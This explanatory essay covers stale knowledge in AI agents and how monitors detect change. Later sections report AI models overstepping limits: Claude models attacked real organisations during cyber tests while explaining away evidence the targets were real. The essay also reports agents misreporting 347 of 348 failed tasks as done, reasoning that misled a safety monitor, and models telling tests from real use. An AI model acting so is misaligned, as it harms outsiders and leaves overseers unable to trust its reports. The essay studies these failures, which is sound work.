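In one test, the researchers gradually added noise to pictures and supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled pictures per step. The error rate, averaged since the start, passed the acceptable limit at step 600. PPRM, which used both kinds of picture, raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled pictures. A monitor that used only the unlabelled pictures never raised one. In a second test, a language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the second model, the alarm came at about step 450.

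The guesses therefore save some time, but most of the delay remains. Part of the delay comes from averaging all results since the start, which lets good early results mask later bad ones. Page's reset avoids this problem. PPRM also needs a correct answer at every step, so although it helps when answers are scarce, it still has to wait for late ones.

### When the first evidence is the disaster

Lorden's formula counts observations but doesn't account for the harm done during each one. Waiting 15 days to notice that shoppers can't find flour is tolerable, but some changes produce no evidence until something terrible happens.

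Suppose the chance that an automated system causes a fatal accident rises from one in a million operations to one in 1,000, and we record only whether each operation causes one. Each safe operation is slightly more likely under the old rate, so it is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A CUSUM total would therefore stay at zero until the first accident, which would come after 1,000 operations on average. Lowering the alarm threshold wouldn't detect the change any sooner.

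The remedy is to record something that changes earlier. If near misses are 100 times as common as fatal accidents and rise in proportion, they will now occur in one operation in ten. The first would come after about ten operations on average, with only about a 1% chance of a fatal accident before it. This works only if the dangerous change also causes near misses and someone has decided beforehand to count them.

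Some failures give no such warning. Sun and colleagues trained weather networks on data without strong cyclones. Checking those networks' everyday forecasts would have revealed nothing wrong until the first strong cyclone arrived.

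## AI agents that rely on outdated memories and dates

Unlike a monitor, which has to wait for evidence of a change, an AI agent can look for it by opening a web page, querying a database or reading a tool's instructions. In recent experiments, agents often didn't look, and they often acted on old information even when they already had the new information.

A language-model agent gets its information about the world from two sources. The first is its training data, which end at a date called the knowledge cutoff. People may use the model for a year or more after that date, but what it learned in training does not change. The second is its memory, made up of notes, conversations and scripts saved from earlier tasks. Software supplies these to the model when a new request resembles an old one.

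Both stores of information become outdated without any signal. When a mill closes, a saved note that it delivers flour on Tuesdays does not change. The note still matches a request for flour as closely as before, so the software is just as likely to retrieve it.

### A model with the wrong year

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025). When he told the model the year, it "refused to believe me that it is 2025", he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Its replies accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once it could search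 the web, it accepted the date and apologised.

Without a clock or a network connection, a model cannot work out today's date, because the same question could arrive on any day. But it could make a much better guess than its training cutoff date. Suppose a company releases a model six months after the cutoff, and people use it evenly over the next 18 months. The average question then arrives 15 months after the cutoff. A model that assumes no time has passed is wrong from the day of its release, and better training could correct that.

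Developers can also include the date in the model's instructions or give it a search tool. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in Google's consumer app, where it has tools, but put the date in May 2024 on Google's site for developers. In another thread, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user described a coding agent that treated 2026 as the future and supplied web references whose links all failed. These are anecdotes, but they fit the DeclineCraft experiment, in which models were much less likely to deny recent events when they had search results.

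A model can use the current date to work out how old its information is. It still won't know which mills have closed since its cutoff, but it can treat that as a known unknown instead of making a confident error. This depends on the model accepting the date, and some models have instead taken a 2026 date as a sign that they were in a simulation.

### Recognising a change without acting on it

People rarely announce that something they said months ago no longer holds. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day asks about gear, and months later mentions having broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers buried the two conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and tested each model with three separate requests:

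- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- a loaded request, such as a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"
- an ordinary request that depends on the new fact, such as a commuting plan for this week

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for remarks about the same fact, such as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. The second is for indirect changes, like the broken leg.

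| Model | Recognises the old fact is outdated | Resists the loaded request | Acts on the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% |

Some scenarios are debatable. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away, though the user might be on holiday. A maintenance plan may also be useful to a cyclist with a broken leg, so the scores on loaded requests probably make the models look worse than they are. Debatable scenarios are a less convincing explanation for Gemini's drop from 92% to 71%, because both figures come from the same scenarios.

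A memory program called LightMem retrieved the newer remark for 77.5% of direct questions, but 56% of the answers that followed were still wrong. For loaded requests, 99% were wrong. LightMem usually kept both remarks without determining which was current. When a new remark arrived, the program found the matching old note in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update.

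In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) measured how well AI agents detect outdated notes separately from how they act. In their game, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares and dies if it steps into a hole. It has a saved note on whether each square is safe. The researchers changed a cluster of squares, which made about 14% of the notes wrong, and gave the agent an up-to-date map. When the map was in text, four models identified the outdated notes well, with average F1 scores above 88 out of 100. The table shows how often the same models died when they had to cross the lake.

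| Model | All notes kept | Notes the model judged outdated removed | No notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

GPT-4o could identify the wrong notes when asked, but when it wasn't asked, it followed them and died in most runs. Replacing its own list of outdated notes to remove with a perfect one made no detectable difference. The remaining deaths must have had other causes. Some were due to bad navigation, since agents without notes also walked into holes shown on the map. Because the map showed every square, accurate notes could not have added any information, so the game measures the harm from bad notes but not the benefit of good ones.

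Detection can also fail. When the map was a picture instead of text, Qwen3.6-Plus still scored 89, but GLM-5.1's score fell to 7. GLM-5.1 flagged 4.5% of the notes that called a new hole safe and 5.0% of the notes that correctly called a square safe, so its judgments hardly depended on the picture. Its explanations expressed no doubt.

### When experience is worse than none

Memory of a successful task can also stop an agent from looking at current instructions. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that schedules a meeting with a calendar tool and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". For the next meeting, the agent receives the updated tool definition but still writes "attendees". The service accepts the request but ignores the unrecognised field, so it stores a meeting with no participants, and the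 agent tells the user that the meeting is scheduled.

The researchers tested six models on a calendar, a task list and an email service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Every agent could search the current documentation. Some documentation was complete, and some left out what a value means, for example by listing priorities from 1 to 4 without specifying whether 1 or 4 is highest.

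| Documentation | No experience | Experience of the current version | Experience of the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The two rows show different failures. With incomplete documentation, an agent could learn that the priority scale had been reversed only by saving a task and looking at the result. Someone had told it what the scale meant during the earlier task, so it was reasonable to trust that meaning until it could check. With complete documentation, an agent could find the answer with one search. Even when the new field name was in the tool definition, agents with outdated experience succeeded only 49% of the time.

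When only the documentation gave the field names, agents with no experience searched it before writing in every run. At most 6% of experienced agents did so, whether or not their experience was still valid. One model identified a field as missing from the current definition but used it anyway, writing in its reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same." More practice lowered the success rate of agents with outdated experience, from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

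The user would seldom have known that a task had failed. Agents given complete documentation reported 347 of 348 failed tasks as done. The services were artificial, but real ones can also fail silently. Xu and colleagues cite a test of commercial services in which four of five ignored an unrecognised field without returning an error.

### How much models differ

Agents abandon an outdated method more easily when it visibly fails. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 28 commands with meaningless names, so they had to learn by trial what each one did. Each episode had five tasks, and between tasks the benchmark shuffled seven of the names among their commands. The researchers counted stale calls, in which an agent used a name that no longer did what it had done before. Some agents also had a memory, which was a list of what each command did that they could update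 during the episode.

| Model | Stale calls per task, without memory | With memory | Episodes completed, without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.67 | 2.05 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.75 | 2.77 | 90% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.38 | 2.76 | 35% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.33 | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.93 | 0.44 | 90% | 95% |

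Memory helped all four models finish more episodes, but it reduced stale calls for only two. Each percentage comes from 20 episodes, so a five-point difference is one episode. A low count of stale calls is not always a good sign. Gemini 2.5 Flash made none and never finished an episode, since an agent that has learned little has little outdated knowledge to act on. One stale call can also be sensible, because it quickly tests whether the old name still works.

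The agents were less efficient after that first surprise. Suppose the name that used to read files now lists folders. The agent can next try the name that used to list folders, and repeat this step with each new result. If it knows all the old names, it will find the file reader within six extra calls. The models mostly used trial and error instead, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average for a completed episode rose from 81 actions to 152. This was partly because it had learned only about 21 of the 28 commands by the end of the first task, so it could reach a command whose old name it didn't know.

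In all these experiments, agents sometimes failed to use new information they had. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the models differed most clearly in whether they checked the result of their own action. Qwen3.8-Flash did so after every write and nearly always corrected its mistake. MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never checked when given complete documentation. Of the 97 runs in which an agent made the outdated request and then read back what the service had stored, 94 ended in a correction. Such a large difference between models on the same tasks suggests that training can reduce the fault. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

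### Storing the grounds of each memory

Xu and colleagues found that notifying the agent that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50% when the documentation was complete. An instruction to check the documentation lowered success to 29% when it was in the agent's standing instructions, but raised it to 99% when it was in the request itself. When the documentation lacked the answer, putting the instruction in the request produced only 25% success. Telling agents to read back the stored result produced 91% success when the documentation held the answer and 69% when it didn't, but more than doubled the number of times the agent had to run the model.

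Another approach is to revise old notes as soon as new information arrives. Chao and colleagues built a memory program, CUPMem, that looks for every note a new remark might affect, directly or indirectly, and marks each one as current, outdated or unresolved. It raised the overall score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, from 9% to 68%. The model still acted on the new fact in only 32% of direct changes and 43% of indirect ones. CUPMem also relies on remarks, so it can miss a change that nobody mentions, such as a phone company giving a friend's old number to a stranger.

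Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, published in November, designed a memory for such silent changes. It stores each answer together with its grounds, the facts that the answer depended on. Suppose an agent has to repay a friend for dinner and has only a phone number:

1. The agent looks up the number, finds the friend's payment account and sends the money. It saves the account, along with the facts that this number belongs to this contact and that this contact uses this account.
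2. For each fact, it also saves a short query that can fetch the current value without altering anything.
3. Before the agent reuses the note, a program runs the queries. If every value matches, the agent can use the saved account. If any value has changed, the program rejects the note and the agent starts again from scratch.

The researchers gave an agent each of 700 tasks six times. After the third attempt, they either left the database alone or edited it so that the right answer changed. The table shows success over the last three attempts.

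| Memory | Database unchanged | Database changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Notes used without checking | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Notes checked before use | 80.7% | 70.6% |

After the change, the agent with unchecked notes acted on the wrong target, for example by paying the wrong person, in 143 of 849 attempts at tasks that involved an action. With checked notes or no memory, it did so once. Checking also cost 26% less per success than solving every task from scratch. Changes elsewhere in the database never caused the program to reject a good note.

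These figures come from a test in which every changed database made the saved answer wrong. In ordinary use, most notes are still true, and when they are, agents with unchecked notes do slightly better. If success varies in proportion to the share of tasks that have changed, agents with either kind of memory succeed equally often when about 5% of tasks have changed. Below that share, agents with unchecked notes succeed more often, though they still send some payments to the wrong people.

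The method has other limits. People wrote the queries for nearly all of the 700 tasks. On 87 unfamiliar tasks, where the model had to write its own queries, success after a change was 55.9%, hardly better than the 55.2% with no memory, though at lower cost. Some queries also check only some of the facts behind an answer. For example, to confirm which song a user plays most, the program rechecks the few songs that were previously at the top, so it would miss one that had risen from far below. If an answer depends on many facts, checking them all can take as much work as starting again.

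Agents can also learn from failed predictions. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps the evidence for each rule it has learned, compares its predictions with what happens, and narrows or drops a rule that fails. The agent recovered from unannounced changes in a simple simulated world. This method suits tasks where a first mistake does little harm, but not tasks such as paying a stranger, where the agent needs to catch the mistake before it acts.

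### When a check is worth making

A check takes time or money, so an agent shouldn't check everything. Let q be the chance that a saved fact is stale, L the loss from acting on it if it is, and c the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. Acting without checking loses qL on average. Checking costs c and avoids that loss. The check is therefore worth making when

qL > c, or equivalently q > c/L

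Suppose a shop loses £200 by ordering from a mill that has closed instead of ordering elsewhere, and calling the mill first costs £2 in staff time. The call is worth making if the chance that the mill has closed is above 2/200, or 1%.

To use the rule, the agent must estimate that chance, which grows with time since the last check. If mills close at a steady rate of λ per day and don't reopen, the chance after t days is

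q = 1 − e^(−λt)

| Average time before a mill closes | Days until a call is worth making | Chance it has closed after 30 days | Average loss from ordering then without calling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1 | 26% | £52 |
| 1,000 days | 10 | 3% | £5.90 |
| 10,000 days | 100 | 0.3% | £0.60 |

The costs are the same in every row, but the right interval between calls ranges from one day to 100. If the shop assumes 10,000 days when the true figure is 100, it will wait 100 days before calling. By then there is a 63% chance that the mill has closed, and an order would lose £126 on average. If the shop makes the opposite mistake, it will spend £2 every day to avoid an average loss of about 2p.

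Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, allow for facts that can become true again. If a fact stops holding at rate λ and is restored at rate μ, the chance that it is stale, starting from a fresh check, is

q = (λ/(λ + μ)) × (1 − e^(−(λ + μ)t))

For example, if a road stays open for 30 days on average and then closes for 10, the chance that it is closed levels off at 25% as the note ages. If driving up to a closed road costs £6 and checking costs £2, the average loss from not checking never exceeds £1.50, so checking is never worth it.

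The rule qL > c also assumes that the agent would otherwise act on its note. When the note is very doubtful, it may be better to ignore it. Suppose a second mill sells the same flour for £20 more. If the shop orders there although the first mill is still open, it wastes £20, so avoiding the first mill loses (1 − q) × £20 on average. The most that a check can save is the smaller of the two losses,

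min(qL, (1 − q)g)

where g is the £20. With these numbers, the shop should call when the chance of closure is between 1% and 90%. Below 1% it should order as usual, and above 90% it should go straight to the second mill.

### Paying for checks from a budget

Wu and colleagues built a scheduler based on this calculation. It also factors in how often the agent will use a fact and how long a fresh answer is likely to stay useful, because one phone call can prevent mistakes in several orders. It then runs the checks with the most value per action. When an ordinary task reveals whether a note still holds, the scheduler uses that evidence without taking an extra action.

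The test of the scheduler used a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a simulated world where sites, paths and prices changed without notice. The agent started with 26 true notes. Without checks, it succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, 6.3% of those that relied on a note that had become false, and 51.1% of all these steps combined. When up to 12 in every 100 actions could be checks, the combined success rate was 61.9% if the agent checked without weighing the value of each check, and 71.9% with the scheduler.

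More checking did not always improve results. With no limit on checks, the scheduler checked on only 11% of its steps. The agent that checked without weighing the value of each check used 71% of its steps on checks with no limit, yet it finished 4.5 points behind the scheduler when the scheduler was limited to 12 checks per 100 steps.

Much of the scheduler's advantage depends on good estimates of the rate of change. Wu and colleagues also tried fixed schedules based on published guesses of how long each kind of fact lasts. These succeeded 68.3% of the time when the guesses were about right, but only 46.7% when the world changed at other rates. The scheduler's success rate stayed between 66.5% and 69.7% across a tenfold range of rates, helped by the free evidence. But it dropped by 13 points when the researchers gave the scheduler badly calibrated estimates of which notes were stale, a larger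 drop than they saw from removing any other part.

An agent can estimate the closure rate from its own records. If it checked 200 suppliers 30 days after last confirming they were open and found that six had closed, about 3% close in 30 days, or about 0.1% a day. That estimate is a belief about the operating context, so it can also go out of date. If a crisis makes closures ten times as common, a ten-day-old note has a 9.5% chance of being wrong instead of 1%, and an order based on it loses £19 on average instead of £2. The agent would keep calling every ten days until enough calls went unanswered to change its estimate.

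## When an AI meets evidence of a changed context and explains it away

An agent can also find evidence that one of its assumptions is wrong, then reason its way back to that assumption. The best-documented cases involve Claude, a family of language models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during safety tests.

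In each test, the model had to find a secret on another machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests had left an internet connection open. The description was accurate for most such tests, and the model could learn that it was wrong for these only from what it encountered.

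Anthropic found the three incidents by searching the records of 141,006 test runs. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, covers all four.

| Model | How its reasoning described the target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Tried eight times to end the task, but the command failed, and it continued |
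| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Continued until the session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, and later real | Stopped after recognising a real company |

### A correct date read as a sign of staging

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet it had reached were real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, for two reasons. It did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. The systems it reached also gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged them.

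The year was 2026. A model whose training data ended earlier may well find the true date strange, but here the outdated assumption led the model to treat accurate evidence as support for a false conclusion. The research model similarly considered whether June 2026 was a false date and the whole test was running inside a sealed copy of the world set in the future.

Some of this scepticism was defensible. Test builders add realistic details on purpose, so a target that looks real may still be simulated, as Anthropic pointed out in July. A perfect copy of the internet would also produce the same outputs as the real one, so no output could rule out a simulation. But such a copy is extremely hard to build, while leaving a connection to the real internet open is an ordinary mistake.

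Suppose a model initially assigns a 94.9% probability to being in a limited simulation, 5% to having an open internet connection, and 0.1% to being in a complete replica of the internet. If it then sees evidence that a limited simulation could not produce, only the last two possibilities remain, and an open connection becomes about 98% likely. Mythos 5 instead described the simulation as very elaborate. When real companies' automated systems reacted to its actions, it interpreted the reactions as scripted parts of the exercise.

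### From false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic said the models had acted on a false belief, "arguably reasonably", because their instructions had misled them. It judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the match between a model's conduct and what its developers intend). It also saw a hopeful pattern, since only the newest of the three models had stopped.

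Over the next six weeks the explanation changed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, still put part of the blame on the misleading instructions, but it also named two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A day later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next models raised the rated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low and cited the incidents as the reason.

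By 9 September, Anthropic had settled on the terms "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It wrote that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong because they relied only on what Claude said it believed.

The two explanations call for different remedies, because a model that is only misinformed needs better information, while one that discounts contrary evidence may discount that information too.

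### The same evidence, alone and in sequence

Anthropic's researchers first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. They showed copies of the model each output from its run separately, without the rest of the record, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% it described the output as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address whether the output was real.

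Comparing 79% with 1% exaggerates the bias, because the researchers asked the copies a question that had seldom come up in Mythos 5's own reasoning. The copies also lacked the instructions saying there was no internet access, and those instructions gave Mythos 5 some reason to doubt what it saw.

The research model allows a fairer comparison, because it spent a long stretch of its run trying to work out whether its internet was real. Copies of this model judged 66% of the evidence from that stretch to be real, whereas the model itself had labelled 31% as real, 38% as simulated and 24% as ambiguous. The gap is smaller than for Mythos 5, but it exists even though the model was investigating the question. When the researchers replayed the stretch, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so its original mistake was not a fluke.

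As evidence built up, Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers paused the record at many points and asked it about this possibility. Around action 70 of 1,881, shortly after it committed to its harmful plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero around action 1,400, when the model carried out the plan.

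One possible cause is that the record had filled with the model's own statements that everything was simulated. During a long run, software sometimes replaces the record with a summary to save space. The share of answers acknowledging real effects fell after the first replacement but jumped back to about 40% after the second, so these results don't establish whether the statements were the cause.

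Given the same evidence, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when the researchers asked normally, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read.

### Doubts that did not change the action

To find out what would have made Mythos 5 stop, the researchers restarted it from chosen points in the record, changed what it had just seen, and let it continue. In one set of replays, they added signs that the internet was real just before it committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless".

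Mythos 5 had continued despite weaker signs that the system was real, but it never continued by its original route once the researchers inserted an unambiguous line saying that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It seems to have taken any remaining doubt about whether the system was real as permission to continue.

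That is a poor rule when the possible harm is large. A check is worth making when the chance of error exceeds the cost of the check divided by the loss the error would cause. Suppose stopping to check with a person costs £50, and acting against a real organisation does £100,000 of damage. The model should then check whenever the chance that the target is real is above 0.05%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put that chance at 5%, a hundred times higher. When the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, though it had learned nothing new. When they asked this follow-up question after it had admitted some risk, it switched to complete certainty in 56% of cases and stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%.

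The researchers also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder worked well when it was the last thing the model had read, but much less well a few turns later.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity can outweigh an earlier instruction, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents. Xu and colleagues found something similar when they told agents to check tool documentation. The instruction worked when it was in the request itself, but not when it was in the agents' standing instructions.

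In its August post, Anthropic advised testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction applies whether or not there is a connection, while a claim about the context can become false without anyone noticing and then support the wrong conclusion.

### How far to trust the replays

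These experiments have several weaknesses. In the longer replays, another model made up the outside world's responses, so Mythos 5 was right when it called its environment simulated. Replays also start partway through a run, with the model's earlier harmful actions already in the record, which may make it more likely to continue. Language models graded most of the answers, and the researchers could not check all of them by hand. Comparisons between conditions, such as 90% against 40%, are therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

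A model's written reasoning may also differ from what drives its behaviour. The researchers looked for doubts missing from the written reasoning with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation, the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. But the tool's output is sometimes made up, and Anthropic calls this evidence inconclusive. It can't establish that the model knew the environment was real and hid this.

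There is better evidence that the reasoning could mislead others. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, itself based on a language model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%, so the argument that everything was simulated had misled the monitor as well.

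METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to the records and to staff, who may share confidential information.

### The model that stopped

Late in its run, the research model recognised a company's name, concluded that the company was real and out of scope, and ended its attack. In July this looked like the behaviour Anthropic wanted. The researchers then replayed the run from that point, allowing up to ten further actions each time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of replays.

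The evidence did have some influence, since the model never backed off when the researchers replaced the real company with a fictitious one. It always backed off when they started its next piece of reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. Like Mythos 5, the model responded reliably to a conclusion that someone had drawn for it, but rarely drew that conclusion from the evidence.

We can't tell from the 5.5% figure how long the attack would otherwise have lasted. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of backing off, the model would have backed off within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If each stretch of reasoning mostly repeated the last, the attack might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

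The model was much more likely to give up when it had a legitimate way to do so. Partway through the original test, its assigned target shut down automatically, which made the task impossible. The model had no option to end the task, and it went looking for another target. When the researchers replayed that moment and told the model it could end the task without penalty if the test itself had broken, it did so within four turns every time.

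When the model did not have that option, the researchers asked it whether it would proceed if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 cases it carried on with the task anyway, usually after arguing that the target was not real.

### A real target assumed to be fair game

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real, and said so in 89% of answers when asked, but it wrongly believed it had permission. The company had almost the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, and the model assumed that the organisers had arranged for the real company to take part. In replays, the model questioned this assumption in its reasoning in only 1.5% of cases.

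Extra evidence that the company was real made no difference because the model already treated the company as real, but evidence about permission made a large difference.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 interacted with the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
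| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When the researchers asked the model whether it was authorised, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. It could answer these questions correctly when prompted but had not raised them on its own. A monitor that checked only whether a model recognised its surroundings as real would have passed Opus 4.7.

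### A second incident, in Britain

Mythos 5 also acted against outsiders in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

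In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted the real maintainer of a piece of public software, whom it described as a "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined how much evidence it would take to change this. Mythos 5 had been working from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulated version of the task, and separately asked it what would happen if it continued.

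With about four added statements, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 statements, it still continued in all 25 runs. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, which came from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three still showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

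Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that the models gave about the maintainer. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and they take this as a sign of motivated reasoning. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the maintainer really was human and a model could only argue otherwise with bad arguments. Repeating the exercise with a simulated maintainer would show whether the errors always favour carrying on.

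The gap between answers and actions is stronger evidence because it does not depend on anyone's judgement of an argument. It also appeared in a different test, run by different investigators, in which nobody had wrongly described the context as offline.

### Whether training can remove the fault

Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but it suggests that training in artificial settings plausibly contributed. Models do much of their training on mock websites and in other such settings, where the thought "this isn't real" is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model used that thought to excuse reckless or dishonest behaviour, mostly in faulty tasks whose intended solution was unavailable. A habit of assuming a simulation when in doubt would work in training but fail in use, as a classifier's reliance on a snowy background does.

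Some training seems to counter the habit of explaining evidence away. In one kind of exercise, developers make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such exercises and one without, and released the one without because staff found it more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 a wider range of these exercises. It averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

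Newer models also do better. On the same scale, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. In 100 simulated scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues based on the British incident, Mythos 5 took the attack to its final stage in 60% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%.

These results favour the view that the fault belongs to particular systems and that developers can reduce it. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that the scenarios were testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to situations that a model doesn't recognise as a test.

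### Telling a test from real use

Several studies have measured how well models can tell a test from real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 records of conversations and agent sessions and asked whether each came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC was as high as 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent sessions, where guessing would score 0.5.

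Their own benchmark has 746 records, drawn from newer tests and more varied real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families they tested. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall, but several generations have appeared since.

Part of this skill may come from superficial cues. Every model that judged the records rated real sessions written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than real sessions written by other models. In one analysis, which model wrote a record accounted for 11% of the variation in the judgements, though this does not indicate whether the record is a test. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's private traffic.

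An AUROC of 0.89 still allows many errors. If the ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width, and the threshold between them makes both kinds of error equally common, the model will mistake about 19% of real sessions for tests. At an AUROC of 0.76, it will mistake about 31%. Either rate would be alarming in an agent that behaves recklessly whenever it takes a session for a test.

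Being able to answer a question about context when asked is also different from raising it unprompted. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found that its models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, or about 7,600 cases per million, even though that traffic was real work. In the simulated British scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the responses it was receiving were fabricated. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that some recent models do respond to real differences between real and simulated settings.

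Models also seem to represent the difference between testing and real use internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

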